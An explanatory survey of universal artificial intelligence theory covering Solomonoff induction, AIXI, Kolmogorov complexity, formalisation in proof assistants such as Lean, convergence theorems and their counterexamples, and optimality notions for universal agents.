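# Machine-checked formalisation of universal intelligence and agent theories

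## What are universal agents, and what does a proof assistant check?

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of ideal predictors and decision makers that have unlimited computing power and almost no advance knowledge of the world they face. Its two central objects are Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence, and AIXI, an agent that uses the same method to choose its actions. No computer can run either one exactly, so nearly everything researchers know about them comes from proofs. Formalisation, also called mechanisation, is a way to test such proofs. Someone rewrites the definitions, theorems and arguments in a formal language, and software called a proof assistant checks every inference.

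### An agent and its environment

The theory describes all behaviour as a loop. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, for example, the agent might receive +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times (Hutter, 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*).

The *history* is everything the agent and environment have exchanged so far. After one pair of chess moves, it might be pawn to e4, pawn to e5, reward 0. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a distribution over actions, for each history. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action. One example is a chess opponent who answers e4 with e5 70% of the time and with c5 otherwise. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal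 AI*, write the policy and environment as functions $\pi$ and $\nu$. Multiplying the probabilities from $\pi$ and $\nu$ over every cycle gives the probability of any finite history.

These definitions are broader than the usual ones in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. They let the next observation depend on the entire past, whereas reinforcement learning normally assumes that it depends only on the current state of the world. No situation therefore occurs twice, and the agent cannot learn by averaging over repeated visits to the same state.

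The *value* of a policy in an environment is the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards discounted. Kim and Lee define it, after a history $h$ that ends just before cycle $t$, as

$$V_\nu^\pi(h)=\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\,\Big|\,h\Big],$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ cycles later and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the result, so that rewards between 0 and 1 give values between 0 and 1.

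*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. Each time the agent chooses 2, there is an even chance that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. Always choosing 1 has value $\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\dots=1$. Always choosing 2 doubles each reward, but the reward in cycle $t$ arrives only with probability $2^{-t}$, so its value is $2(\frac14+\frac1{16}+\dots)=\frac23$.

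When the agent knows its environment, finding the best policy is a long but ordinary calculation called expectimax. The agent starts from the last cycle, averages over what the environment may send after each action, picks the action with the highest average, and then repeats this one cycle earlier. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treats expectimax as standard decision theory in new notation and lists the assumptions that keep it well defined: finitely many actions and perceptions, bounded nonnegative rewards, and a finite horizon. With infinitely many actions, for instance, there may be no best one.

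### Short programs and missing probability

An agent that does not know its environment needs to divide its belief among the possible ones. The theory includes every environment that some program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The definition of "program" depends on a fixed *universal machine* $U$, a single computer that can run any program.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes this machine output $x$:

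$$K(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p): U(p)=x\}.$$

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* traces this idea and its close relatives to Ray Solomonoff in 1964, Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966 and 1975. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because its program needs only the number one million, which takes about 29 bits in a suitable code, and an instruction to print that many zeros. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near a million, because fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Choosing a different universal machine changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. More seriously, no program computes $K$. A search can lower the upper bound on $K(x)$ by finding shorter programs for $x$, but an even shorter one may still be running,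 and no general method can tell whether it will ever finish.

Weighting hypotheses is the job of a *Bayesian mixture*, a weighted average of all the hypotheses in a class $\mathcal M$:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu\,\nu(x).$$

Suppose a mixture gives weight ½ each to two hypotheses about a coin, that it always lands heads and that it is fair. The mixture gives the first toss a ¾ chance of heads. If the first three tosses are heads, the weight of the fair-coin hypothesis falls to 1/9, and the mixture gives the fourth toss a 17/18 chance of heads. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the first tail eliminates the always-heads hypothesis, and the mixture predicts ½ for every later toss, although each toss is determined by the one before. Mixtures work well when the true hypothesis belongs to the class of hypotheses being mixed, an assumption that researchers call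 *realisability*.

A further complication is that some programs stop producing output. A program may print 0110 and then compute forever without printing a fifth symbol, so its weight counts towards 0110 but towards neither of the two continuations. The result is a *semimeasure*, a probability-like assignment in which the continuations of a string may have less total weight than the string itself. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the empty string has weight 1 and the strings 0 and 1 have weight ¼ each, so half the weight is lost at the first symbol. No more is lost after that. One can interpret the missing half either as the chance that the sequence ends or as the chance that the predictor merely stops producing output.

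As Wyeth and Hutter point out, no algorithm can determine which programs compute genuine probability measures, so the theory can't simply exclude such defective hypotheses. It therefore keeps all the *lower semicomputable* semimeasures, those that a program can approximate from below, even without a computable bound on the remaining error. The approximation runs more and more programs for longer and longer and adds a program's weight whenever it prints the string in question, so the total can only rise.

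### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

Solomonoff's prior puts these pieces together. In symbols,

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

$M(x)$ is the sum of the weights of all minimal programs whose output begins with $x$. A one-bit program has weight ½, and each additional bit halves the weight, so a ten-bit program contributes 1/1024. The sum equals the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$ when its input is a stream of fair coin flips. Since the sum includes the shortest program for $x$, $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(x)}$, so simple strings have high prior probability.

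A program is minimal if no shorter beginning of it already produces $x$. The sum counts only minimal programs because adding any further bits to a program that prints $x$ gives another program that prints $x$, and counting all those extensions would make the sum infinite. The machine used to define $M$ also differs slightly from the one used to define $K$, because it may go on printing forever instead of having to print exactly $x$ and halt. Informal papers often write $U$ for both machines.

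Solomonoff set out the approach in a technical report that Monash University's *Ray J. Solomonoff* dates to 4 February 1960, and published it in a journal in 1964. In the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he wrote, "Few rigorous results are presented." The main convergence theorem came in 1978. It states that predictions made with the prior converge to the true probabilities whenever those are computable. Later authors often replace the sum over programs with a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this mixture as closely related to $M$.

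AIXI extends the prior from prediction to action. Hutter put the model forward in the 2000 paper, under the name AIξ, and in 2012 gave its simplest version in one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, $k$ is the present cycle and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that, given the actions, would produce exactly these observations and rewards, and weights each program by $2^{-\ell(q)}$. AIXI learns only by dropping programs that contradict what has already happened. The square bracket is the total reward from cycle $k$ to cycle $m$. The alternating sums and maxima are the expectimax calculation, which works back from the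 last cycle to the present one, averaging over what the environment may send and choosing the best action in each cycle. AIXI takes the action with the highest resulting value.

A toy case shows how the formula produces exploration without an added bonus for curiosity. Suppose there are only two possible environments. In both, the left button always gives a reward of ½. The right button always gives 0 in the simpler environment, a one-bit program, and 1 in the other, a two-bit program. The weights are ½ and ¼, so the agent starts with odds of two to one against the second environment. With one cycle left, the right button has an expected reward of ⅓, so the agent presses left. With three cycles left, the agent tries the right button first. It has a one in three chance of finding that the button gives 1 and collecting 3 in total, and a two in three chance of getting 0, switching to left and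 collecting 1 in total. The average is 5/3, compared with 3/2 from pressing left throughout.

The real AIXI does this over infinitely many programs, which is why Hutter calls it a definition more than an algorithm. It is only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as a reference point, taking it as the upper bound on intelligence under the Legg–Hutter score. This score averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones, and is not computable either. AIXI ranks highest because of how Shane Legg and Hutter defined the score. Further theorems are needed to show how well it does in any one environment.

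### How a proof assistant works

A user gives a proof assistant definitions, a formal statement and a proof. A small program inside the assistant, the *kernel*, then accepts or rejects the proof. HOL4, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean all work roughly this way. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to its reference manual, and the first official version came out in June 2014.

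A proof that 3 is an odd number, lightly adapted from de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, takes three lines:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem odd_three : odd 3 :=
  ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The top line defines `odd n`, for a natural number `n` (`Nat`), as the proposition (`Prop`) that n = 2k + 1 for some k. The middle line names the theorem `odd_three` and, after the colon, gives its statement, `odd 3`. The sign `:=` means that a proof follows. The bottom line is the proof. Because the statement claims that a certain number exists, the proof gives that number, 1, and then shows that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1, which `decide` does by calculation. If 1 were replaced with 2, the proof would have to show that 3 = 5, and Lean would reject it.

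Every theorem in Lean is a type, and a proof is an object of that type, as Zhang (2025) explains in an appendix for newcomers to *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*. Checking a proof is the same kind of work a compiler does when it rejects code that adds a number to a name. Few users write the proof object by hand. Instead they call *tactics*, which are programs such as `decide` that construct parts of it. Some tactics are complicated, but a faulty one can't get an invalid proof accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic has built.

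For this reason developers keep the kernel small. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions of Lean's logic. Outsiders can also write their own kernel and compare results. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presents one written in Lean itself. It runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original and can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main shared library.

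Every proof rests on axioms, statements that the system accepts without proof. The Lean manual's section on validating proofs lists three as standard. One makes propositions equal when each implies the other, another allows a choice of an element from any nonempty type, and the third lets users treat equivalent objects as equal. Users can also declare their own axioms. Someone formalising AIXI could, for example, declare as an axiom that a universal machine with the right properties exists. The statements of later theorems that relied on this axiom would not show the assumption, whereas they would if it were written as a hypothesis.

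Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a proof, with a warning, so that authors can lay out a long argument and fill the gaps later. Internally, `sorry` becomes an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. The tick marks in Lean's editor reveal a `sorry` in the theorem on the screen, but not one in an earlier lemma that the theorem relies on. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, reveals both because it lists every axiom the theorem depends on. This is the easiest thing to check when a project announces a finished proof.

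Formalisation projects build on libraries of already checked mathematics. One such library, Mathlib, held more than 200,000 theorems in over 2.2 million lines by de Moura's count in March 2026. A project that needs real numbers, infinite sums or probability measures can import them from it. Names in a library can mislead, though. Zhang, whose project concerned Markov chains, warns that Mathlib's `IsMarkovKernel` means only that certain probabilities add up to 1, and has nothing to do with the Markov property (that a process's next state depends only on its present one).

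### Three separate questions

When a proof assistant accepts a theorem about a universal agent, its kernel has checked that the theorem follows from its definitions, hypotheses and axioms. Apart from a small risk of bugs in the kernel, this check is as reliable as any in mathematics.

Human readers must judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. If the definition of `odd` above were changed to `n = 2 * k + 3`, the proof assistant would still accept a theorem named `odd_three`, with 0 as the witness, although 1 would not be odd under that definition. Zhang notes that there is in general no automatic way to check a formal statement against its informal original, and de Moura also leaves it to people to read the statement.

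In universal AI, the statement to be proved is sometimes unsettled. Hutter's one-line definition of AIXI sums undiscounted rewards over a fixed lifetime and ranges over all programs. Kim and Lee use the name AIXI for the best policy in a mixture over any countable class of environments, with discounted rewards over an infinite lifetime and probabilities that sum to one. A checked theorem about one of these agents does not automatically apply to the other.

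A subtler choice in formalising the theory is whether to represent an environment by a semimeasure over whole histories or by one over observations and rewards with the actions held fixed. The two descriptions are equivalent in general, but according to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the equivalence does not seem to hold when both are restricted to the lower semicomputable case, which AIXI needs. The choice may therefore change which environments the theorem covers.

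A proof assistant cannot check whether a theorem's premises are true of anything real. Hutter assumes that some computable probability distribution generates the environment. This may be true of our world, but it is doubtful for a world that contains a second AIXI, since no program computes what AIXI does. Kim and Lee need a similar premise for an agent they designed, which predicts its own future rewards. The agent's hypotheses must include a correct one about the consequences of its behaviour, but that behaviour depends on the hypotheses. They can satisfy this requirement with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that consult the same device.

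Premises matter just as much in proofs about agents that people build. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring, and Zhang's Lean proof shows that these estimates converge to the correct values with probability one. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, step sizes that shrink at a particular rate, and a policy for choosing actions that stays fixed during learning. Practitioners usually let the policy change as the agent learns, and Zhang counts that version among the harder ones still to formalise.

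## What is proved about universal prediction?

Solomonoff's 1978 convergence theorem states that when a computable measure generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, the universal prior's predictions have a finite expected total error. The proof takes three short steps and works for any Bayesian mixture that includes the true source, even one with only two coins as possible sources.

### From a mixture to an error bound

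Suppose coin A lands heads ¾ of the time and coin B ¼ of the time, and a mixture gives each hypothesis weight ½. Someone tosses coin A four times and gets heads, heads, tails, heads. Each head triples the odds in favour of A, and each tail divides them by three.

| Toss | Weight of coin A beforehand | Mixture's chance of heads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | heads |
| 2 | 3/4 | 5/8 | heads |
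| 3 | 9/10 | 7/10 | tails |
| 4 | 3/4 | 5/8 | heads |

The mixture's probability for the whole string is the product of the chances it gave to the actual results: ½ × ⅝ × 3/10 × ⅝ = 15/256. Coin A alone gives the string 27/256. The mixture's figure could not have been less than half of that, because A's probability enters the average with weight ½ and B's share cannot be negative. In general, if the true source $\mu$ has weight $w_\mu$ in a mixture $\xi$, then for every string $x$

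$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ w_\mu\,\mu(x).$$

This is the *dominance inequality*, and it is the only fact about the mixture that the rest of the proof uses.

Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, turns dominance into a limit on error by taking logarithms. The ratio $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$ is at most $1/w_\mu$, so its logarithm is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. For the four tosses the logarithm is ln(27/15), about 0.59, and the limit is ln 2, about 0.69. The probability of a string is a product of one-step probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per step. Averaging over all the strings that $\mu$ might generate gives

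$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[d_t]=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right]\le\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},\qquad d_t=\sum_{a}\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\ln\frac{\mu(a\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(a\mid x_{<t})}.$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ denotes the first $n$ symbols, $x_{<t}$ denotes the symbols before step $t$, and $a$ ranges over the possible next symbols. $d_t$ is the *relative entropy* between the true and predicted probabilities at step $t$, which is zero when they agree and grows as they differ more. The bound on the right does not depend on $n$, so it holds for sequences of any length.

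The last step converts relative entropy into squared error. If the true chance of a 1 is $y$ and the predicted chance is $z$, then

$$2(y-z)^2\ \le\ y\ln\frac{y}{z}+(1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-z}.$$

The right side is the relative entropy. The left side is the squared error added up over both symbols, since a prediction that is too high for 1 is too low for 0 by the same amount. At the first toss of coin A the two sides are 0.125 and about 0.131. Writing $s_t$ for this squared error, the three steps together give

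$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}[s_t]\ \le\ \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

For the two coins, the expected total cannot exceed 0.69. The first toss adds 0.125 to the total, and the second adds about 0.094 on average.

In the universal mixture, a computable measure $\mu$ has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The bound on the total expected squared error is then $K(\mu)\ln 2$. (Hutter's bound is half as large because he counts the error on only one of the two symbols.) If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, the total is at most about 69.3, so the expected squared error exceeds 0.01 at no more than 6,931 steps.

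The bound limits the total error, but not when large errors occur. For example, a source that emits a million 0s and then only 1s has a short program, but a predictor that has seen only 0s will make a large error at the switch.

The prediction errors converge to zero because the expected sum of their squares is finite. If the squares had a positive chance of adding up to infinity, their expected sum would be infinite too. So the sum is finite with probability one, and its terms must then shrink to zero.

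When the prior is Solomonoff's sum over programs, $K(\mu)$ has an added constant that depends on the universal machine, so the figure of 69.3 holds only up to that constant. The prior also loses probability at some steps, as the previous section explained. Hutter corrects this by rescaling its two predictions to sum to one. Rescaling can only raise them, so dominance still holds.

Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, show that prediction errors are unlikely to far exceed the bound on their average. They measure the error at each step by the *Hellinger distance*, the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. The expected number of steps at which this distance reaches $\varepsilon$ is at most $\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac1{w_\mu}$, and the chance that the number reaches $\frac1\varepsilon(\ln\frac1{w_\mu}+c)$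 is at most $e^{-c/2}$. For a 100-bit source and a threshold of 0.01, the chance of 7,932 or more such steps is below 0.7 per cent.

Small squared errors do not by themselves ensure few wrong guesses. Hutter considers predictors that guess each symbol at random, using their own predicted probabilities. The squared-error bound would allow a predictor that uses the true probabilities to err with chance about $1/n^2$ at step $n$, for a finite expected total, while a mixture erred with chance about $1/n$, for an infinite one. Hutter rules this out with a separate inequality. If $E$ is the expected number of wrong guesses made with the true probabilities, and $H$ is the total relative entropy, then guessing with the universal prior adds at most $H+\sqrt{2EH}$ expected wrong guesses. For a 100-bit source, $H$ is at most about 69. The prior therefore makes at most about 69 expected wrong guesses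 on a computable sequence, where $E$ is zero. If the source is noisy and $E$ is 1,000, the prior adds at most about 442.

### What the proof assumes

One of the derivation's three premises is realisability, without which there is no weight $w_\mu$ for the inequality. For the universal prior, this means that a computable measure generates the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, recalls the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as anyone knows, is not bound by the computational limits that bind statisticians.

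The true source must also have positive weight. Any positive weights give convergence, and favouring simple hypotheses, those with short programs, affects only how large the bound is for each source. Sterkenburg concludes that dominance makes the predictor reliable, and he doubts that simplicity adds anything to the explanation. He therefore questions the common claim among advocates that Solomonoff induction justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

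The third premise is that the true source is a measure, not just a semimeasure. The averaging step relies on this when it replaces sums over short strings with sums over longer ones. If the source might stop, the sums differ, and Sterkenburg notes that it is not fully clear what convergence to such a source would mean. Hutter and Muchnik's bound requires only the source to be a measure, so the mixture may lose probability.

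The proof does not assume that the symbols are independent, that their frequencies converge, or that the mixture is computable. This makes formalisation easier, because one can prove the error bound for any countable class of measures without defining a Turing machine. Computability theory is needed only to show that a particular prior dominates every computable measure.

A related guarantee assumes no true source, and so does not require realisability. It measures predictors by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the symbol that occurs. Sterkenburg shows that on every finite sequence, a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor in its pool by at most the logarithm of that predictor's inverse weight. In the coin example, the mixture's total log loss is 0.59 more than coin A's, within the limit of 0.69. The conclusion is weaker, because the mixture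 may do badly if every predictor in the pool does.

### Almost every sequence and every random sequence

Convergence with probability one allows exceptions, as long as they have total probability zero. Any single infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence on any particular one. It also does not guarantee that the exceptions are all atypical sequences, such as a fair coin landing heads forever.

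*Martin-Löf randomness* is a precise definition of what it means for a sequence to be typical. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for $\mu$ if it passes every randomness test that a program could carry out, such as a check of its long-run frequencies. Equivalently, there is a constant $c$ such that $M(x_{1:n})\le c\,\mu(x_{1:n})$ for every $n$, where $M$ is the universal prior. The alternating sequence 0101… is not random for a fair coin, because its probability under $\mu$ halves at each step, while its probability under $M$ never falls below a fixed positive number, since a short program generates the whole sequence. The random sequences have total probability one, so they seem to be exactly the set on which predictions should converge.

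For some years the literature contained proofs that a universal prior's predictions converge to those of the true computable distribution on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik report that the proofs in the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi and in a later paper were wrong. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, asked whether the textbook result was true. He and Muchnik found that it is false for at least some universal priors.

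The counterexample starts from a universal prior $M$ and builds a binary sequence $\alpha$ one symbol at a time. The $n$th symbol is 0 if appending 0 gives a string with prior probability at most $2^{-n}$, and 1 otherwise. The first $n$ symbols then always have prior probability at most $2^{-n}$, which is their probability under a fair coin. So $\alpha$ is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, and the right prediction at each step is to give each symbol probability ½.

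Hutter and Muchnik then construct a bad hypothesis $\nu$, which assigns fair-coin probability only to the infinite sequences that come before $\alpha$ in dictionary order. Wherever the next symbol of $\alpha$ is 0, any sequence that matches $\alpha$ up to that point and then has a 1 comes after $\alpha$ and gets no probability, so $\nu$ predicts 0 with certainty. No program computes $\alpha$, but a program can approach it from below in dictionary order, which makes $\nu$ lower semicomputable. They then mix $\nu$ with $M$, using weights 8/9 and 1/9. The mixture still dominates everything that $M$ dominates, so it is also a universal prior. But wherever $\alpha$ has a 0 followed by a 1, which happens at a fraction of positions that does not shrink to zero, the mixture predicts 0 with probability at least ⅔, so its predictions never settle at ½.

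This left open whether a better choice of prior would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, proved that every universal mixture fails to converge on some sequence that is random for a fair coin. They left open the case of universal priors that cannot be written as mixtures. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends Hutter and Muchnik's construction and one of Lattimore and Hutter's two arguments from fair coins to any computable source whose one-step probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

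Hutter and Muchnik construct a lower semicomputable predictor that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but it is not universal, because it does not dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Lattimore and Hutter add that nobody knows how fast such predictors converge. They also cite Miyabe's theorem that every universal prior converges on *2-random* sequences, which pass even tests that use an oracle for the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops).

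The 1978 theorem still holds, because a fair coin has probability zero of producing one of the bad sequences. But changing the quantifier from "for almost every sequence" to "for every random sequence" makes the theorem false, and experts published proofs of the false version.

### How computable is the prior?

The prior $M$ is lower semicomputable, but *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that it is not computable. If $M$ were computable, one could compute a sequence by writing 0 whenever the predicted probability of a 1 is above ½, and 1 otherwise. Each step would at least halve the prior probability of the string, so after $t$ steps it would be at most $2^{-t}$. But because the sequence would be computable, dominance implies that its prior probability could never fall below some fixed positive number, which is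 a contradiction.

Predictions are harder to compute than $M$ itself. The probability that $y$ follows $x$ is the ratio $M(xy)/M(x)$. The estimates of $M(xy)$ and $M(x)$ both rise as the computation continues, so the ratio can move either way. For example, if the estimates are 0.01 and 0.02, the ratio is ½. If the estimate of $M(x)$ then rises to 0.04, the ratio falls to ¼, and it may rise again later. An estimate of the ratio, unlike an estimate of $M$, is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound. Leike and Hutter prove that this conditional form is limit computable but not lower semicomputable.

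Solomonoff's rescaled prior restores the lost probability and is a proper measure, but it is also only limit computable. If one instead removes every program that prints only finitely many symbols, the result is not even limit computable for some universal machines, because the removal requires knowing which programs will stop printing. The versions predict equally well in the limit in some respects, but they differ in how far a program can approximate them, so anyone who formalises the theory has to say which version a theorem concerns.

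### Putnam's diagonal argument

The sequence that defeats a computable prior is an instance of an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. Putnam required a universal method of prediction to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he showed that no method meets both conditions.

Sterkenburg gives a simple version of the proof. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most ½. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never converges on it. For example, Laplace's rule of succession predicts a 1 with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ ones in $n$ symbols. If ties are always broken in favour of 1, the construction produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Laplace's rule never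 gives the actual next symbol a probability above ½, although the pattern is simple.

No computable measure dominates all computable measures. Solomonoff's theory, in the form that Leonid Levin made rigorous, seems to avoid this problem by using lower semicomputable semimeasures, some of which dominate every member of their own class. A similar problem arises for ordinary computable functions. No program that always halts can simulate every program that always halts, but a universal program exists if programs are allowed to run forever.

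Sterkenburg objects that this escape works for the prior but not for its predictions. If a program could approximate the predicted probabilities from below, we could use it to compute a sequence on which the predictor fails. We would add 1s until the approximation showed that the predictor gives another 1 a probability above ½. This must happen, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable and the predictor converges on it. We would then add a 0 and repeat the process indefinitely. The predictor would favour a 1 just before each 0, so it would never converge, which contradicts its reliability on computable sequences. Leike and Hutter had already proved in a different way that the predictions are not lower semicomputable, but Sterkenburg's proof makes the link with Putnam clear.

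Admitting all limit-computable predictors does not help either, because the original argument applies again when ordinary computation is replaced by computation with an oracle for the halting problem. Sterkenburg concludes that the two arguments together rule out a universal predictor at every level of the standard hierarchy of computability.

One reply is to drop the requirement that the predictor be computable and value it only for its reliability. This position is consistent, and the convergence theorem fully supports it. But it weakens the case for semimeasures, because a mixture of all computable measures is just as reliable and loses no probability.

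A more practical reply is that people can approximate the predictions, but they have to stop the approximation at some point to make a forecast. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's argument rules it out as a universal method. Without such a rule, people still cannot use the method. Defenders can say that Solomonoff's predictor is the best available compromise because it is almost computable and reliable over a huge class. Sterkenburg answers that if both of Putnam's conditions are real requirements, coming close to meeting them is not enough, and no universal method exists. His case is strong against the claim that Solomonoff solved the problem of induction, but it does not affect the mathematical results, which do not depend on the predictor being computable.

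### The choice of universal machine

The prior depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes the usual constructions, random programs and mixtures, as equivalent up to multiplicative constants. The same holds for priors built on two different machines, since each machine can run a simulator of the other. A 100-bit simulator increases the error bound by about 69.3.

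That constant has no upper limit. One can design a universal machine on which the one-bit program 0 prints a particular record of a million coin tosses, while every ordinary program starts with an extra 1. The record then has a prior probability of at least ½, whereas on a machine without this feature it would normally be close to $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Sterkenburg notes that if two machines are fixed in advance, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero as the sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, the ratio between its two prior probabilities can be anything, depending on which machines one then picks.

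How much the weights can change when the machine changes depends on how they are defined. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* weights each hypothesis by the chance that a stream of random bits begins with some encoding of it, rather than by its shortest encoding alone. According to the article, changing the machine can change these weights by more than a constant factor, which is not true of the usual weights.

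The standard reply to machine dependence is the convergence theorem. If the source is computable, then with probability one, predictors based on any two universal machines both approach the true probabilities, so their disagreement vanishes in the limit. The theorem doesn't help with short sequences, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two such predictors there are particular sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

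Sterkenburg also reports a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth published in 2023. Defenders answer the objection that universal prediction is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations, and the objection that it depends on the choice of machine by pointing to convergence in the limit. They cannot use both answers, because two computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions, even when the source is computable.

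One could also argue that some universal machines are more natural than others. This argument may succeed, but it needs support from outside the theorem, which holds equally for all universal machines. Sterkenburg thinks it would amount to arguing for particular assumptions about the data, which every practical learning method needs anyway.

A predictor can eventually overcome the bias that a badly chosen universal Turing machine introduces into its prior, because its predictions do not affect the sequence it sees. An agent's actions do affect what it sees, and Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does not explore enough to overcome the bias in its prior.

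## What is proved about universal agents, and what is proved against them?

The convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction guarantees less for AIXI than for a predictor, because an agent's actions affect what it sees. In 2003 Hutter wrote that there were strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". The theorems behind that claim are correct, but later results show that some of them require little of an agent.

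### Bayes optimality and the Legg–Hutter score

AIXI is any policy that maximises value in a universal mixture $\xi$ over environments, so it is *Bayes optimal* by definition. The existence of such a policy requires proof. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, list the premises: rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount weights have a finite sum, and there are finitely many actions and percepts (a percept is an observation together with its reward).

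The value of a policy in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. The Legg–Hutter intelligence score is this average, taken before the first action:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu V_\nu^\pi=V_\xi^\pi.$$

AIXI maximises this quantity, so its top score only restates its Bayes optimality. The formula above covers all lower semicomputable environments and uses discounting, whereas Legg and Hutter's original 2007 definition covers only computable probability measures and has no explicit discounting.

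No policy scores 0 or 1, because the class contains an environment where every reward is 1 and another where every reward is 0. Computable policies can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards after the first 459 cycles carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so a table listing AIXI's action for every history in those 459 cycles would score within 0.01 of AIXI. Such a table exists and is computable because it is finite. However, it would need about $2^{459}$ entries even with only two possible percepts, and no general method produces it.

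### Pareto optimality

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, because a policy that did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, which already maximises that average. This requires only that every environment in the class has positive weight.

Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all lower semicomputable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that resigns every game of chess on the first move. Pareto optimality is therefore useless for choosing between policies in that class, although in a class with one environment it is the same as optimality.

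The proof takes any policy $\pi$ and any rival that supposedly beats it. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. One can then write an environment that reproduces this history and gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one $\pi$ would take (resigning, for the chess policy), and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it does not beat $\pi$ everywhere. The environment is computable even when $\pi$ is not, because its program contains only one finite history and one action.

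The environments in this proof need only finitely many states, so restricting the class to finite-state environments would not make the theorem hold.

### Learning and the self-optimising theorem

In any environment in its class, as AIXI acts, the value that its mixture assigns to its own policy converges to the true value with probability one. Researchers call this *on-policy* convergence, and it does not cover the actions that AIXI does not take.

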